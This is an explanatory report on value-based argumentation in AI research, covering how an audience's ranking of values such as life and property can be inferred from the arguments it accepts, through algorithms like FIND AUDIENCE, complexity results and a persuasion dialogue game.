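# Inferring an audience's value ordering through argumentation dialogue

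## Arguments, values and audiences

Value-based argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence research with roots in legal theory and the philosophy of practical reasoning. It models disputes in which people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do because they rank the values at stake differently. A questioner can therefore infer something about a person's ranking from the arguments that person accepts, rejects or defends. Since the early 2000s, researchers, many of them at the University of Liverpool, have built algorithms and dialogue games to do this. Some of these lead a person to settle on a ranking they did not have before.

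A recurring example is a disagreement about income tax. One person argues that the government should raise the tax to promote equality. Another replies that it should not, because enterprise deserves its reward. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, points out that these arguments conflict, yet neither person is likely to withdraw. The first can even accept that it is right to reward enterprise, as long as doing so does not reduce equality. A listener who finds no fault in either argument but sides with the higher tax reveals that they rank equality above enterprise. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains*, limit this conclusion to the given situation.

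### Attack and defeat

The formal treatment starts from the argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It is a pair ⟨X, A⟩, where X is a finite set of arguments and A is the set of attacks between them, with ⟨x, y⟩ in A when x attacks y. The framework does not represent what the arguments say. In Dung's version every attack succeeds, which suits mathematical arguments better than arguments about matters such as tax policy. A value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, adds a set V of values and a function η that assigns to each argument x the value η(x) that accepting x would promote. A value here is a social or personal good, such as equality or life, not a measure of an argument's strength.

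An audience is a party, or a kind of party, identified by its value ordering. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, write this ordering as a relation R on the set of values V, where ⟨v, w⟩ ∈ R means that the audience ranks v above w. If v is above w and w is above u, then v is above u, and no two values may each be above the other. An audience may leave some pairs unranked, but a *specific audience* ranks every pair. If an audience ranks both liberty and equality above enterprise but doesn't rank them against each other, two specific audiences are compatible with it, one for each order of liberty and equality. An audience that ranks none of its k values is compatible with k! specific audiences.

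An argument x *defeats* y for audience R when

⟨x, y⟩ ∈ A and ⟨η(y), η(x)⟩ ∉ R.

An attack by x on y succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks y's value above x's. It therefore always succeeds when the two arguments have the same value or when the audience has not ranked their values.

A set of arguments is *admissible* for an audience if no member defeats another and every outside argument that defeats a member is itself defeated by a member. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

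The tax quarrel can be modelled as a framework of two arguments, *e* ("raise the tax, for the sake of equality") and *n* ("raising it would discourage enterprise"), where *n* attacks *e*. For an audience that ranks enterprise first, the preferred extension is {*n*}. For an audience that ranks equality first, the attack fails and the preferred extension is {*e*, *n*}, so an argument is accepted together with its attacker. People do reason this way when they say "even though it will discourage some enterprise, raise the tax". To settle what such an audience should do, Bench-Capon and colleagues count only the accepted arguments that make no failed attacks, which here leaves *e*.

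A framework without values may have several preferred extensions, with no ground for choosing between them, or only the empty one. A VAF gives each specific audience exactly one preferred extension, provided no cycle of attacks lies within a single value. Bench-Capon regards such cycles as paradoxes or dilemmas. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, and all three promote the value of life. If a is accepted, b is defeated, so c survives and defeats a, and the only preferred extension is therefore empty. A cycle of four such arguments has two preferred extensions and no value by which to choose between them. The condition excludes some real predicaments, those that set one life against another, unless the modeller splits the value. The twelve-argument version of the insulin case below does this by treating each person's life as a separate value.

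In *Value-based Argumentation*, a survey of the field, Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove this by taking any cycle and finding its lowest-ranked value. Given the condition, an argument with that value must somewhere in the cycle attack one with a higher value, and that attack fails. Deleting all the failed attacks therefore leaves no cycles, and a finite framework without cycles always has an argument that nothing attacks. The audience must accept that argument and reject whatever it defeats, then set these aside and repeat the process on the remainder. It never has a choice, so it ends with one preferred extension, which is never empty. This takes O(|X| + |A|) steps, that is, time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. The proof needs a complete ranking, because attacks between two unranked values succeed in both directions and a cycle that runs through them can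 survive.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will die unless he breaks into the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, and uses hers. The legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie both discussed the case. Dunne and Bench-Capon reduce it to four arguments:

- **A** (life): Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla's life.
- **B** (life): Hal may take it, because otherwise he will die, while the threat to Carla is only potential.
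- **C** (property): Hal may not take it, because it is Carla's.
- **D** (property): Hal can replace it once the emergency is over.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The fourth attack, from B to D, comes from Christie, who thought Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace what he took. (The printed text has A attacking D, but then both orderings would lead to {B, D}. The published results therefore require B as the attacker, as does Christie's reason.) Without values, the attacks among B, D and C form a cycle and the only preferred extension is empty, which is why the case appears to be a dilemma.

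If the audience ranks life above property, C's attack on B fails. Nothing else attacks B, so B is accepted. B defeats A and D, and once D is defeated, nothing defeats C. The preferred extension is therefore {B, C}. This means that the insulin is Carla's, but Hal's need overrides her ownership.

If an audience ranks property first, B's attack on D fails, so D is accepted and defeats C. B is then accepted too, and it defeats A. The preferred extension is {B, D}, so Hal may take the insulin, and he meets the property claim by replacing it.

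B is *objectively acceptable*, which means every specific audience accepts it. C and D are *subjectively acceptable*, which means at least one specific audience accepts each of them. Some papers use this term only for arguments that some but not all specific audiences accept. A is *indefensible* because no specific audience accepts it.

These classes help identify which answers are useful for inferring an ordering. If a person says that Hal may take the insulin, the questioner doesn't learn whether they rank life above property, because both orderings lead to that conclusion. The questioner learns just as little if the person rejects A. Only the choice between C and D distinguishes the two orderings. How much a questioner can learn also depends on the structure of the framework. Bench-Capon, in *Agreeing to Differ*, compares two rings of four arguments with two values. If the values alternate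 round the ring, the two orderings produce preferred extensions with no argument in common. If arguments with the same value are next to each other, both orderings produce the same extension, so two people who rank the values in opposite ways will agree about every argument.

### Where orderings come from

The term "audience" comes from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law who published *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in 1958. They saw the purpose of argument as winning or strengthening the assent of particular people. According to course notes on the book from McMaster University, they define an audience as everyone the speaker wishes to influence, and the speaker has to know its culture, its social functions and the premises it accepts. Perelman later wrote that when people oppose each other over a decision, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation".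 *Values 1*, an article from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, explains in its account of Perelman that people can only rank conflicting values, because they cannot reject one as false the way they must with contradictory statements of fact.

A VAF keeps the value ranking from Perelman's account of an audience and drops most of the rest. Two people with different cultures and different degrees of trust in the speaker count as the same audience if they rank the values the same way. This large simplification makes it possible to compute an audience.

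The other main idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who held that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain this by what Searle called direction of fit. Beliefs have to match the one actual world, but people deciding how to act try to make the world match what they want, and they can want different things without anyone being mistaken. Modellers therefore usually give factual arguments the value "truth" and require every audience to rank it first, since otherwise a party could dismiss an awkward fact by declaring a preference.

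Searle also denied that people usually have their preferences before they deliberate. Searle (2011), in *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?*, the Spanish translation of a chapter of *Rationality in Action* (2001), gives the example of a traveller who wants to go to Paris and believes that flying is the best way. The same traveller does not want to spend the money, queue at the airport or eat the food on the plane, and by equally good reasoning comes to want not to fly. Searle grants that the traveller may prefer Paris with discomfort to comfort without Paris, but argues that deliberation typically produces such a preference.

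This argument rests on an example about desires for particular things, not a ranking of values like equality and enterprise. "Typically" also allows for people who made up their minds long ago. Bench-Capon and colleagues extend the claim to values, saying that people rarely come to a debate with a firm ordering. They add a qualification that seems right, which is that people rarely come with an open mind either. Their example is a politician drafting a programme, who knows that a tax rise would lose votes and so rejects every argument that leads to one, while insisting on the arguments for the party's core aims. The politician starts by liking some arguments and disliking others, and the value ordering is whatever is needed to defend those preferences together.

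"Inferring an ordering" can mean discovering a ranking the party already holds or leading the party to commit to a new one. If the party already ranks equality above enterprise, the questioner's conclusion is right if it matches that ranking and wrong otherwise. If the party had no ranking of the two, the dialogue leads it to adopt one and answer for it afterwards. There is then no earlier ranking to match, so the new one can be judged only by whether it is consistent, whether it supports the arguments the party cares about, and whether the party is willing to stand by it.

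Revealing an existing value ordering and forming one during the dialogue look alike on paper. In both cases, R starts empty, and each declared preference adds a pair to R, which disables some attacks and rules out some specific audiences. Bench-Capon and colleagues write in one place of orderings coming to light and in another of preferences as a result of constructing a position. We cannot tell from a transcript alone which took place; we need evidence from outside the dialogue, such as what the person chose before anyone asked. Whether questioning itself forms orderings is an empirical question.

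In the persuasion game that Bench-Capon sketches, a player who declares a preference is bound by it and by everything that follows from it together with earlier declarations. Neither player may afterwards use an attack that the preference blocks. Someone who has defended the tax rise by ranking equality above enterprise cannot, in the same dispute, use an argument from enterprise to defeat another argument from equality. A persuader can therefore get agreement on something uncontroversial, draw out the ranking it requires, and then show that the ranking obliges the other party to accept something it would have preferred to resist. This seems a fair way to persuade, but a ranking conceded to rescue a favourite argument is weak evidence of what the person valued beforehand.

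### What both sides have to share

All of this assumes that the parties share the same arguments, attacks and value labels. Bench-Capon and colleagues presume that the parties agree on the set of values and on which value each argument promotes. Arguments may be introduced one at a time, as Dunne and Bench-Capon think they usually are, but both sides must interpret each argument the same way once it is introduced. Each argument is labelled with a single value, a restriction that *Preference-based argumentation* lifts by allowing an argument to promote several. The list of values is usually drawn up for a particular problem, so an ordering of life and property inferred from the insulin case may not apply to a dispute about inheritance.

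The assumption about labels is demanding because a listener can reject an argument for an action without ranking its value below another. Bench-Capon lists several ways to resist such an argument. A listener can deny that the circumstances are as described, that the action would promote the value, or that the value is worth promoting at all. She can also propose another action that would promote the same value, or hold that a different value matters more. The methods assume that every value has some force for everyone, and they treat every refusal as a preference for a different value. But a listener who rejects the tax rise because she doubts that it would reduce inequality has revealed nothing about how she ranks equality against enterprise. If the questioner concludes that she ranks enterprise first, no later step of the algorithm will catch the mistake.

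The inferred ordering depends as much on the choice of attacks. In the four-argument case, someone who thinks Hal may take the insulin but should replace it accepts B and D, and so ranks property above life. Bench-Capon's earlier analysis of the same story began with two arguments. The first is that Hal was justified because his life was at stake. The second, which attacks the first, is that anyone who infringes another's property owes compensation. With only these two arguments, someone who thinks Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it accepts both, which is possible only if they rank life above property. Nearly the same verdict therefore leads to opposite orderings in the two versions.

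## Working back from accepted arguments to an ordering

Once a questioner has settled on one framework, an ordering determines which arguments a specific audience accepts. The inverse problem is to find an ordering that explains everything a party accepts. The input is a VAF ⟨X, A, V, η⟩ and a set S of arguments from X. The output is an ordering for which S is the preferred extension, or a report that there is none. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, use "inverse problem" for any task that recovers an unknown input from a known output, and they list preference elicitation among the applications.

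The party has to give a verdict on every argument, because an argument missing from S counts as one the party rejects. Having all these verdicts makes the problem much easier to solve than it looks.

### FIND AUDIENCE

In 2004, Dunne and Bench-Capon published FIND AUDIENCE, an algorithm for inferring a value ordering from the arguments a party accepts. Bench-Capon and colleagues restated it in 2007. The algorithm relies on two facts. If a party accepts both an argument and its attacker, it must rank the argument's value above the attacker's. If a party with a complete ranking rejects an argument, an argument it accepts must defeat that one.

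The algorithm builds up a ranking R as follows:

1. Start with R empty.
2. For every attack from x to y where both are in S, fail if x and y have the same value. Otherwise add ⟨η(y), η(x)⟩ to R, which ranks y's value above x's.
3. Add every pair that follows by transitivity.
4. Fail if R now ranks two values each above the other.
5. Take each argument z outside S in turn.
   - (a) If some member of S has the same value as z, look for a y in S that attacks z and whose value R does not rank below z's. Fail if there is none.
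   - (b) If no member of S has z's value, choose any y in S that attacks z and add ⟨η(y), η(z)⟩ to R. Fail if there is none.
6. Add every pair that follows by transitivity, and return R.

In the insulin case, A and B promote life, and C and D promote property. B attacks A and D, C attacks B, and D attacks C. Suppose a party accepts {B, C}. Step 2 finds one attack inside the set, from C on B, and adds ⟨life, property⟩ to R. Steps 3 and 4 change nothing. Outside the set, A passes step 5a because B attacks it and has the same value. D passes because B attacks it and R does not rank property above life. The algorithm correctly returns life above property.

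For {B, D}, B attacks D, so step 2 adds ⟨property, life⟩. B again defeats A, and D defeats C. The algorithm returns an ordering with property above life.

The other fourteen subsets fail. {C, D} fails at step 2, because D attacks C and both promote property. {A, C} fails at step 5a, because only B attacks D and B is not in the set. Someone who accepts one of these subsets isn't choosing between life and property in the way the framework assumes. They may have misread an argument or seen an attack that the modeller left out.

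Dunne and Bench-Capon give the running time as O(|X|²), where X is the set of arguments. The preferences returned by step 2 must hold, but those from step 5b need not, although Dunne and Bench-Capon describe both as necessary. Suppose x and y, with values p and q, both attack a rejected argument z whose value t belongs to no accepted argument. If the algorithm chooses x, it returns p above t. But a party that ranks q first, t second and p last also rejects z, because y defeats it. A questioner should therefore treat a pair from step 5b as one possible reason for the rejection.

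### A gap in step 5a

Step 5a has a more serious fault. The counterexample and repair here come from a check made for this report, not from the published papers.

Step 5a checks that R does not already rank z's value above that of its attacker y, but it adds nothing to R to rule out that ranking later. A complete ranking that extends R may therefore place z's value above y's. If it does, y's attack on z fails, and z may belong in the preferred extension.

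Let S = {x, y}, where x has value v, y has value w, and neither attacks the other. The only other arguments are z₁, which has value v and is attacked only by y, and z₂, which has value w and is attacked only by x. Step 2 finds no attacks inside S, so R is still empty at step 5a. Both z₁ and z₂ pass, since an empty R ranks no value above another, and the algorithm returns the empty ordering.

According to the published theorem, every specific audience compatible with the returned ordering accepts exactly S. The ordering returned here is empty, so either ranking of v and w should lead an audience to accept exactly {x, y}, but neither does. If v is above w, y's attack on z₁ fails and the preferred extension is {x, y, z₁}. If w is above v, x's attack on z₂ fails and the preferred extension is {x, y, z₂}. An audience accepts exactly {x, y} only if it leaves v and w unranked, so that both attacks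 succeed. A real person could well leave them unranked.

The same gap gives wrong answers where a right one exists. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) describe six arguments about a city development project. Arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. Argument a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c. A party that ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability last accepts {a, d, e, f}. Given this set, FIND AUDIENCE ranks economics and traffic above sustainability but doesn't rank those two against each other. That allows the order economics, traffic, sustainability, for which the preferred extension is {b, c, e, f}. The party's rejection of c shows that traffic must rank above economics, because only f attacks c.

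Simply recording a preference in step 5a would not be enough, because z may have several attackers in S and the wrong choice could cause a contradiction later. It is safer to build the ranking from the top:

1. For every attack from x to y inside S, fail if the two have the same value. Otherwise note that η(y) has to be above η(x).
2. Place a value next in the ranking if it meets two conditions. Every value that has to be above it is already in place, and every argument outside S with that value has an attacker in S whose value is either the same or already in place.
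3. Repeat step 2 until the ranking is complete. Fail if values remain and none of them qualifies.

If this procedure finishes, every attack inside S fails because the target's value ranks above the attacker's. Every argument outside S has an attacker in S with an equal or higher value, so S defeats it. Since S has no internal defeats and defeats everything outside it, S is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it. S is therefore the preferred extension.

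If some complete ordering explains S, the procedure cannot get stuck, because the highest value in that ordering not yet placed always meets both conditions. Everything above it is already in place, including every value that must rank above it. Since the ordering explains S, each argument outside S with this value has a successful attacker in S, and the attacker's value must be the same or higher. Placing one value never disqualifies another, so the procedure never needs to backtrack. Each round takes one pass over the arguments and attacks, and k values need at most k rounds.

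In the counterexample, v and w can each be placed only after the other, so the procedure correctly fails. In the city case, it places traffic, then economics, then sustainability. When several values qualify at once, trying each one produces every complete ordering that explains S.

People often name only some of the arguments they accept. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a variant of FIND AUDIENCE that seeks an ordering under which S is merely admissible, so that the party may accept other arguments too. Step 5 of the variant considers only the outside arguments that attack a member of S, but it requires a counterattack even where a preference would be enough. Given S = {B} in the insulin case, the variant fails because C attacks B and B does not attack C, although a party that ranks life above property can hold B without answering C. The top-down procedure can handle this problem if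 it requires an attacker in S only for an outside argument that attacks a member of S whose value is not yet in place.

### Why one argument is harder than a whole set

Explaining a single accepted argument is no easier than explaining a complete set of verdicts, because deciding whether at least one specific audience accepts a given argument is NP-complete. Checking a proposed ordering is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve many other hard problems quickly. Kim and colleagues observe that ten values have 10! orderings, or about 3.6 million. Twenty values have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

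Finding the ranking is harder when only one of the party's accepted arguments is known, because it also requires working out which other arguments defend that one, and a preference that helps one defender may disable another. If the complete set S of accepted arguments is known, then every argument's status is known too, and only the ranking remains to be found.

The proof by Bench-Capon and colleagues translates logical formulas into VAFs. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a ring of four arguments in which two values alternate. The value an audience ranks higher determines which opposite pair of arguments it accepts, so one ranking stands for true and the other for false. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a target argument and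 has the same value as the target, so no preference can block the attack. The target survives only if accepted arguments from the rings defeat every clause argument, which happens only if the assignment makes every clause true. Finding an audience that accepts the target therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

Adding an argument that only the target attacks extends this proof to objective acceptability. Every specific audience accepts the new argument exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding objective acceptability is therefore co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions where a single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no.

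A questioner usually wants to know whether accepting x shows that the party ranks v above w. Dunne and Bench-Capon call the pair ⟨v, w⟩ *critical* for x if some specific audience that ranks v above w accepts x and none that ranks w above v does. Testing this requires finding one audience of the first kind that accepts x, which is an NP problem, and ruling out every audience of the second kind, which is a coNP problem. They show that the test is complete for Dᵖ, the class of problems that combine an NP problem and a coNP problem in this way.

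A single answer can be enough to determine the whole ordering. Suppose we know only that a party in the city case has a complete ranking of the values and accepts a. Since b attacks a and has the same value, a can be accepted only if an accepted argument defeats b. Only d can do this, so the party must rank economics above sustainability. Argument c attacks d and has the same value as d, and only f can defeat c, so the party must also rank traffic above economics. The full ordering, from highest to lowest, is therefore traffic, economics, sustainability. We could infer nothing about the ordering from the party's acceptance of f, because nothing attacks f.

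In this example, each step had only one possible defender. Kim and colleagues show that the general problem stays hard even when each value has at most two arguments and only one attack runs between arguments with the same value, although Paul Dunne had conjectured that limiting either number would make it easy. With up to three arguments per value, the problem is hard even if the attacks form a tree. It is easy if each value has at most two arguments and the arguments split into two groups with no attacks inside either group. It is also easy for frameworks that remain close to a tree after links are added between all arguments with the same value.

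These results describe how the work grows in the worst case. Disputes with four or five values are still manageable, since a computer can easily try all 24 or 120 orderings. For larger disputes, a questioner can ask for more verdicts until the set is complete, or use a dialogue game that builds the ordering move by move.

### When to add an argument and when to stay silent

Dunne and Bench-Capon also had in mind people in the middle of a dispute, who know which arguments they want to see accepted but are unsure how they rank the values. As new arguments arrive, such a person has to decide whether to say anything more. Dunne and Bench-Capon suggest the following rule, where H is the framework so far and S is the set the person wants as the preferred extension:

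- If S is already a preferred extension of H for some ordering, and the person is willing to accept that ordering, stay silent.
- Otherwise look for a new argument p such that S together with p is a preferred extension of H together with p, and put p forward.
- If there is no such p, look for a new argument q such that S alone is a preferred extension of H together with q, and put q forward.

A participant checks first to avoid a contribution that would lead to an outcome they don't want if the opponent said nothing more and the dispute ended there.

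Suppose that A, B and C are the only arguments in the insulin case. Hal wants the others to accept B, which lets him take the insulin, and to reject C, the claim that it is Carla's property. {B} is not a preferred extension, because B doesn't attack C. If he adds D, the promise to replace the insulin, {B, D} becomes a preferred extension, but only for someone who ranks property above life. If Hal would rather rank life first, he can let C be accepted and add no argument, because {B, C} is already a preferred extension for that ordering.

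The last part of the rule can never help someone with a complete ranking. If S defeats everything outside it after q is added, it already did so before, because q is not in S and so contributes none of those defeats. The gap in step 5a also matters here. A person who wanted {x, y} in the counterexample would learn from FIND AUDIENCE that a suitable audience exists, and so would stay silent even though no complete ranking supports that set.

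### Listing every explanation

*Preference Elicitation in Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2020) tries to list all the preferences that could explain a conclusion. In its formalism, arguments rest on assumptions, and a set of assumptions attacks another assumption by implying its contrary. Preferences rank the assumptions instead of values. They also have a stronger effect than in a VAF, because an attack reverses direction if any member of the attacking set ranks below the target. A party therefore cannot accept both sides of a conflict in the way that the supporter of the tax rise accepted both *e* and *n*.

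In their example, a traveller called Alice uses an online journey planner. The model's three assumptions are plane, train and air-conditioned vehicle. Plane and air conditioning together imply the contrary of train, and train and air conditioning together imply the contrary of plane. Without preferences, there are two preferred extensions, one for each way of travelling, and both include air conditioning. If Alice chooses the train, the planner can infer that she prefers trains to planes and use this for its next recommendation.

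The algorithm goes through the accepted assumptions and distinguishes three cases:

- A set of assumptions attacks an accepted assumption *a*, and no unattacked assumption defends *a*. Then *a* must rank above at least one of its attackers and below none of them.
- Accepted assumptions attack a rejected assumption *b*, which does not attack them back. Then *b* may rank below each of them or level with it, but not above.
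- A set attacks an accepted assumption *a*, but accepted assumptions that nothing attacks defend it. Then the conclusion does not depend on how *a* compares with its attackers, and the algorithm lists all three possibilities: above, level and below.

The algorithm then combines the possibilities from all the cases. Its worst-case complexity is exponential, partly because the output can be long. Ten comparisons of the third kind would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Other algorithms shorten the output by picking out the preferences that appear only in explanations of one conclusion and those shared with the other conclusions.

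Mahesar and colleagues evaluate the algorithm by working through the travel example, without data from real travellers. For the conclusion in which Alice flies, the algorithm lists six sets of preferences, three of which are impossible. One ranks train below plane, plane level with air conditioning, and air conditioning level with train. The list also omits a valid explanation, that Alice values air conditioning most, then plane, then train. The algorithm's first case rules this out by requiring that plane not rank below any of its attackers, although under the rules of the formalism one lower-ranked attacker is enough to reverse the attack. So the proofs that the algorithm finds all and only the correct explanations cannot be right as they stand.

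The authors also suggest that the planner could learn that Alice likes air-conditioned vehicles if the train company or airline advertises them. But her choice in this model cannot show that preference, because both options include air conditioning.

Zaninotto and colleagues return to the question of whether any explanation exists, this time for rankings of individual arguments. The party labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. They study four rules for what happens when an argument attacks one that the party prefers to it. The attack may disappear, as in a VAF; it may reverse; it may disappear only if the target attacks back; or the second and third rules may operate together. In most cases, the question can be answered in polynomial time. Under reversal, for example, an explanation exists exactly when no accepted argument conflicts with another accepted argument or an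 undecided one, every rejected argument attacks or is attacked by an accepted one, and every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle.

A ranking of arguments is less useful than a ranking of values outside the dispute it came from. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that preferring one argument to another has almost no consequences for other choices, while a preference between values applies to every argument that promotes them. If Alice's choice shows that she ranks comfort above speed, the planner can infer much more about her next journey than if it shows only that she prefers one argument about trains to one about planes.

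### Several people and one framework

In *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017) ask whether a single framework can explain the differing views of several people. They use a different kind of evidence, in which each person reports which arguments they know and which attacks between those arguments succeed. The reports are *rationalisable* if one master set of attacks, one assignment of values to arguments and one value ordering per person together explain them. Each person's reported attacks must be exactly the master attacks between arguments they know that their ordering does not block.

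One of their examples is a city council considering a ban on diesel cars in the centre to reduce pollution. Someone objects that artisans cannot afford to replace their vehicles. The same framework explains why a councillor who ranks environmental responsibility above social fairness will not count this as a successful attack on the ban, while a colleague with the opposite ranking will.

If the master attacks are known and each argument may have its own value, checking one person's report is simple. Every attack in the report must also be in the master set. Leaving out an attack from a on b means ranking b's value above a's, so the omitted attacks must not form a cycle. Someone who leaves out the attacks from a on b and from b on c ranks c's value above a's, and so must also leave out any attack from a on c.

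Whether people may leave values unranked also matters here. Suppose that a attacks b, b attacks c and a attacks c, and that someone reports that every attack succeeds except a's attack on c. This person must rank c's value above a's. But in a complete ranking, the other two attacks succeed only if a's value is at least as high as b's and b's is at least as high as c's, which would make a's at least as high as c's. The report is therefore consistent only if the person does not compare b's value with either of the others. A questioner who insists on a complete ranking would wrongly conclude that no ranking could explain the report.

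Some pairs of reports have no common explanation even with unranked values. Suppose one person reports that a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, while another knows the same arguments but sees no successful attacks. The master set has to include all three attacks, since preferences can block attacks but not create them. The second person would then have to rank b's value above a's, c's above b's and a's above c's, which is impossible.

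With no limit on the number of values, each person's report can be checked separately in polynomial time. But if every argument may have its own value, the explanation is only a ranking of arguments, so Airiau and colleagues also consider a cap on the number of values. The problem remains easy for one person with a complete ranking, but it is NP-complete for several people who may know different arguments when the cap is three or more.

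The proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. Arguments stand for points, attacks for links and values for colours. For every pair of arguments, there is a person who knows only those two and reports no successful attack. If one argument attacks the other, this person must rank one value above the other, so the two arguments need different values. With at most two values, the problem is easy again if everyone knows the same arguments.

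A failed explanation may be the most useful result in practice. One person's answers may not reveal a disagreement about the attacks or labels. In a shorter account of the work, Airiau and colleagues note that failure can indicate where people interpret an argument differently or associate it with different values. They suggest that an online debating platform could check for inconsistencies as people contribute and ask for clarification when one appears. A successful explanation is weaker evidence because a flexible enough set of values can fit reports that differ for some other reason.

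People are more likely to say which arguments they accept than which attacks they think succeed, but many frameworks may be compatible with the same accepted set. Airiau and colleagues propose generating candidate frameworks for each person and keeping only combinations that one master framework could explain.

### Arguments with several values

When an argument may promote several values, as Souhila Kaci and Leendert van der Torre allow in *Preference-based argumentation*, "v₁ is preferred to v₂" becomes a statement about two sets of arguments, which may overlap. They distinguish three meanings:

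- Every argument for v₁ ranks above every argument for v₂.
- The best argument for v₁ ranks above the best argument for v₂.
- The worst argument for v₁ ranks above the worst argument for v₂.

Bench-Capon's framework, which gives each argument one value, uses the first meaning. The other two are weaker and allow exceptions. Kaci and van der Torre's main example concerns someone deciding whether to watch a football match on the evening before an exam. One of the stated preferences is for education over enjoyment, in the second meaning. The argument that there is an exam to prepare for promotes education and ranks above both arguments from enjoyment. The argument that children must go to school, labelled with both education and short-term pleasure, ranks below them. The preference still holds because the best argument for education ranks above both arguments from enjoyment.

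Working back to a value ordering is much harder when an argument can promote more than one value. The person rejects the argument that watching the match would let them discuss it with friends the next day, which promotes both enjoyment and social life. If each argument promoted only one value, a questioner could infer that education ranks above that value. Here the rejection might reflect a low ranking of enjoyment, of social life or of this particular argument. Another argument based on social life, that many people will watch because the teams are Barcelona and Arsenal, is among the highest-ranked.

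Stated preferences also leave some arguments without a place in the ranking, and two methods can fill the gaps. The optimistic method ranks every argument as high as the preferences allow, and the pessimistic method ranks it as low as possible. Suppose that arguments A, B and C promote v₁, v₂ and v₃, that B and C attack each other, and that the only stated preference is v₁ over v₂. The optimistic method puts A and C above B, so C defeats B and the party accepts A and C. The pessimistic method puts B and C together below A, so B and C defeat each other, and the grounded extension, which contains only the arguments the party must accept, is just A.

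A questioner who sees someone accept C and reject B might therefore conclude that the person ranks v₃ above v₂, even though the person has never compared them. Kaci and van der Torre's algorithms run only forwards, from stated preferences to accepted arguments. To reverse them, a questioner would have to know what the person means by "preferred" and how they treat values they have not compared, and a list of accepted arguments shows neither.

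## A dialogue game that builds a position and an ordering together

FIND AUDIENCE requires a decision on every argument, but people in a dispute have often decided about only a few, wanting to keep some and refusing to use others. Between 2005 and 2007, Bench-Capon and colleagues developed a dialogue game that starts from this partial information. A proponent defends the arguments that a person wants to keep, an opponent looks for arguments that defeat them, and the proponent's replies gradually build a value ordering.

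### Desired, optional and rejected arguments

The party first sorts the arguments into *desired* ones, which it insists on, *rejected* ones, which it refuses to rely on, and *optional* ones, which it will use if they help. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that in a lawsuit this sorting is largely settled in advance. A litigant must keep the arguments that the case depends on and those that rest on well-established precedents, and must reject those that would decide the case for the other side. Arguments from weaker precedents and disputed interpretations are optional. The game then identifies which optional arguments the litigant needs, and which conflicts of values the court would have to resolve in the litigant's favour.

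The proponent tries to turn the desired arguments into a position. A position contains every desired argument, no rejected ones, and only those optional arguments that help defend a desired one, directly or through a chain of counterattacks. It must also be admissible under at least one value ordering.

A position need not contain everything that its audience accepts. Sorting an argument as rejected only prevents the proponent from using it, and does not guarantee that the final ordering leads to the argument's rejection.

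### The two stages

The proponent opens by putting forward all the desired arguments. The opponent and the proponent then take turns. The opponent plays one argument at a time and never declares a preference. The proponent can reply with an argument, one or more value preferences, or both. Each preference stays in force for the rest of the dialogue, and the preferences together make up the ordering R, which starts empty. A player with no legal move loses.

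The first stage removes conflicts among the desired arguments. The opponent plays a desired argument that defeats at least one other, and the proponent has to rank the value of each argument it defeats above the value of the argument played. Suppose someone wants to keep two arguments from the four-argument insulin case: B, that Hal may take the insulin because he will otherwise die, and C, that he may not take it because it is Carla's. C attacks B, so the opponent plays C and the proponent ranks life above property.

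The proponent loses at this stage if the two arguments have the same value or if the new preference contradicts earlier ones. Different moves would not have helped, because an audience can accept an argument together with its attacker only if a preference blocks the attack. The party then has to sort the arguments again, but Bench-Capon and colleagues leave open how.

In the second stage, the opponent plays arguments from outside the position. Each must defeat some member, and no member may already defeat it. If the opponent plays y against a member x, the proponent has four possible replies:

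- **W1:** Add an optional argument that is certain to defeat y and has no conflict with the position. It is certain to defeat y if it attacks y and either has the same value as y or has a value that R already ranks higher.
- **W2:** Rank x's value above y's, so that y's attack fails. This is impossible if the two values are the same or if R already ranks y's value higher.
- **W3:** Add an optional argument that attacks y and has no conflict with the position, and rank its value above y's.
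- **W4:** Add an optional argument that attacks y but conflicts with a member of the position, and declare the preferences needed to remove the conflict and secure the attack on y.

The proponent tries these replies in order, from the least commitment to the most. A new argument is a commitment because the position may have to defend it against further attacks. Bench-Capon and colleagues regard a preference as a heavier commitment, since the proponent must respect it in every later reply. W1 comes first because it leaves the ordering unchanged. W2 adds a preference but no argument to defend. W3 adds both, and W4 usually needs further preferences to fit the new argument into the position.

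This order is meant to help the proponent survive later attacks. It is a sensible rule for winning, but it is not based on which preference the party is more likely to hold.

### What a win guarantees

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the game is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the proponent wins, the arguments played form a position and the declared preferences form an ordering that supports it. This holds because no reply leaves a conflict inside the position, and the opponent runs out of moves only when the position defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members.

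Completeness means that if some position contains the desired arguments, the proponent can win at least one dialogue. The proof takes a smallest such position and a smallest ordering that supports it. The proponent can answer every attack using only arguments from that position and preferences from that ordering. Both are finite, so the dialogue ends with a win for the proponent.

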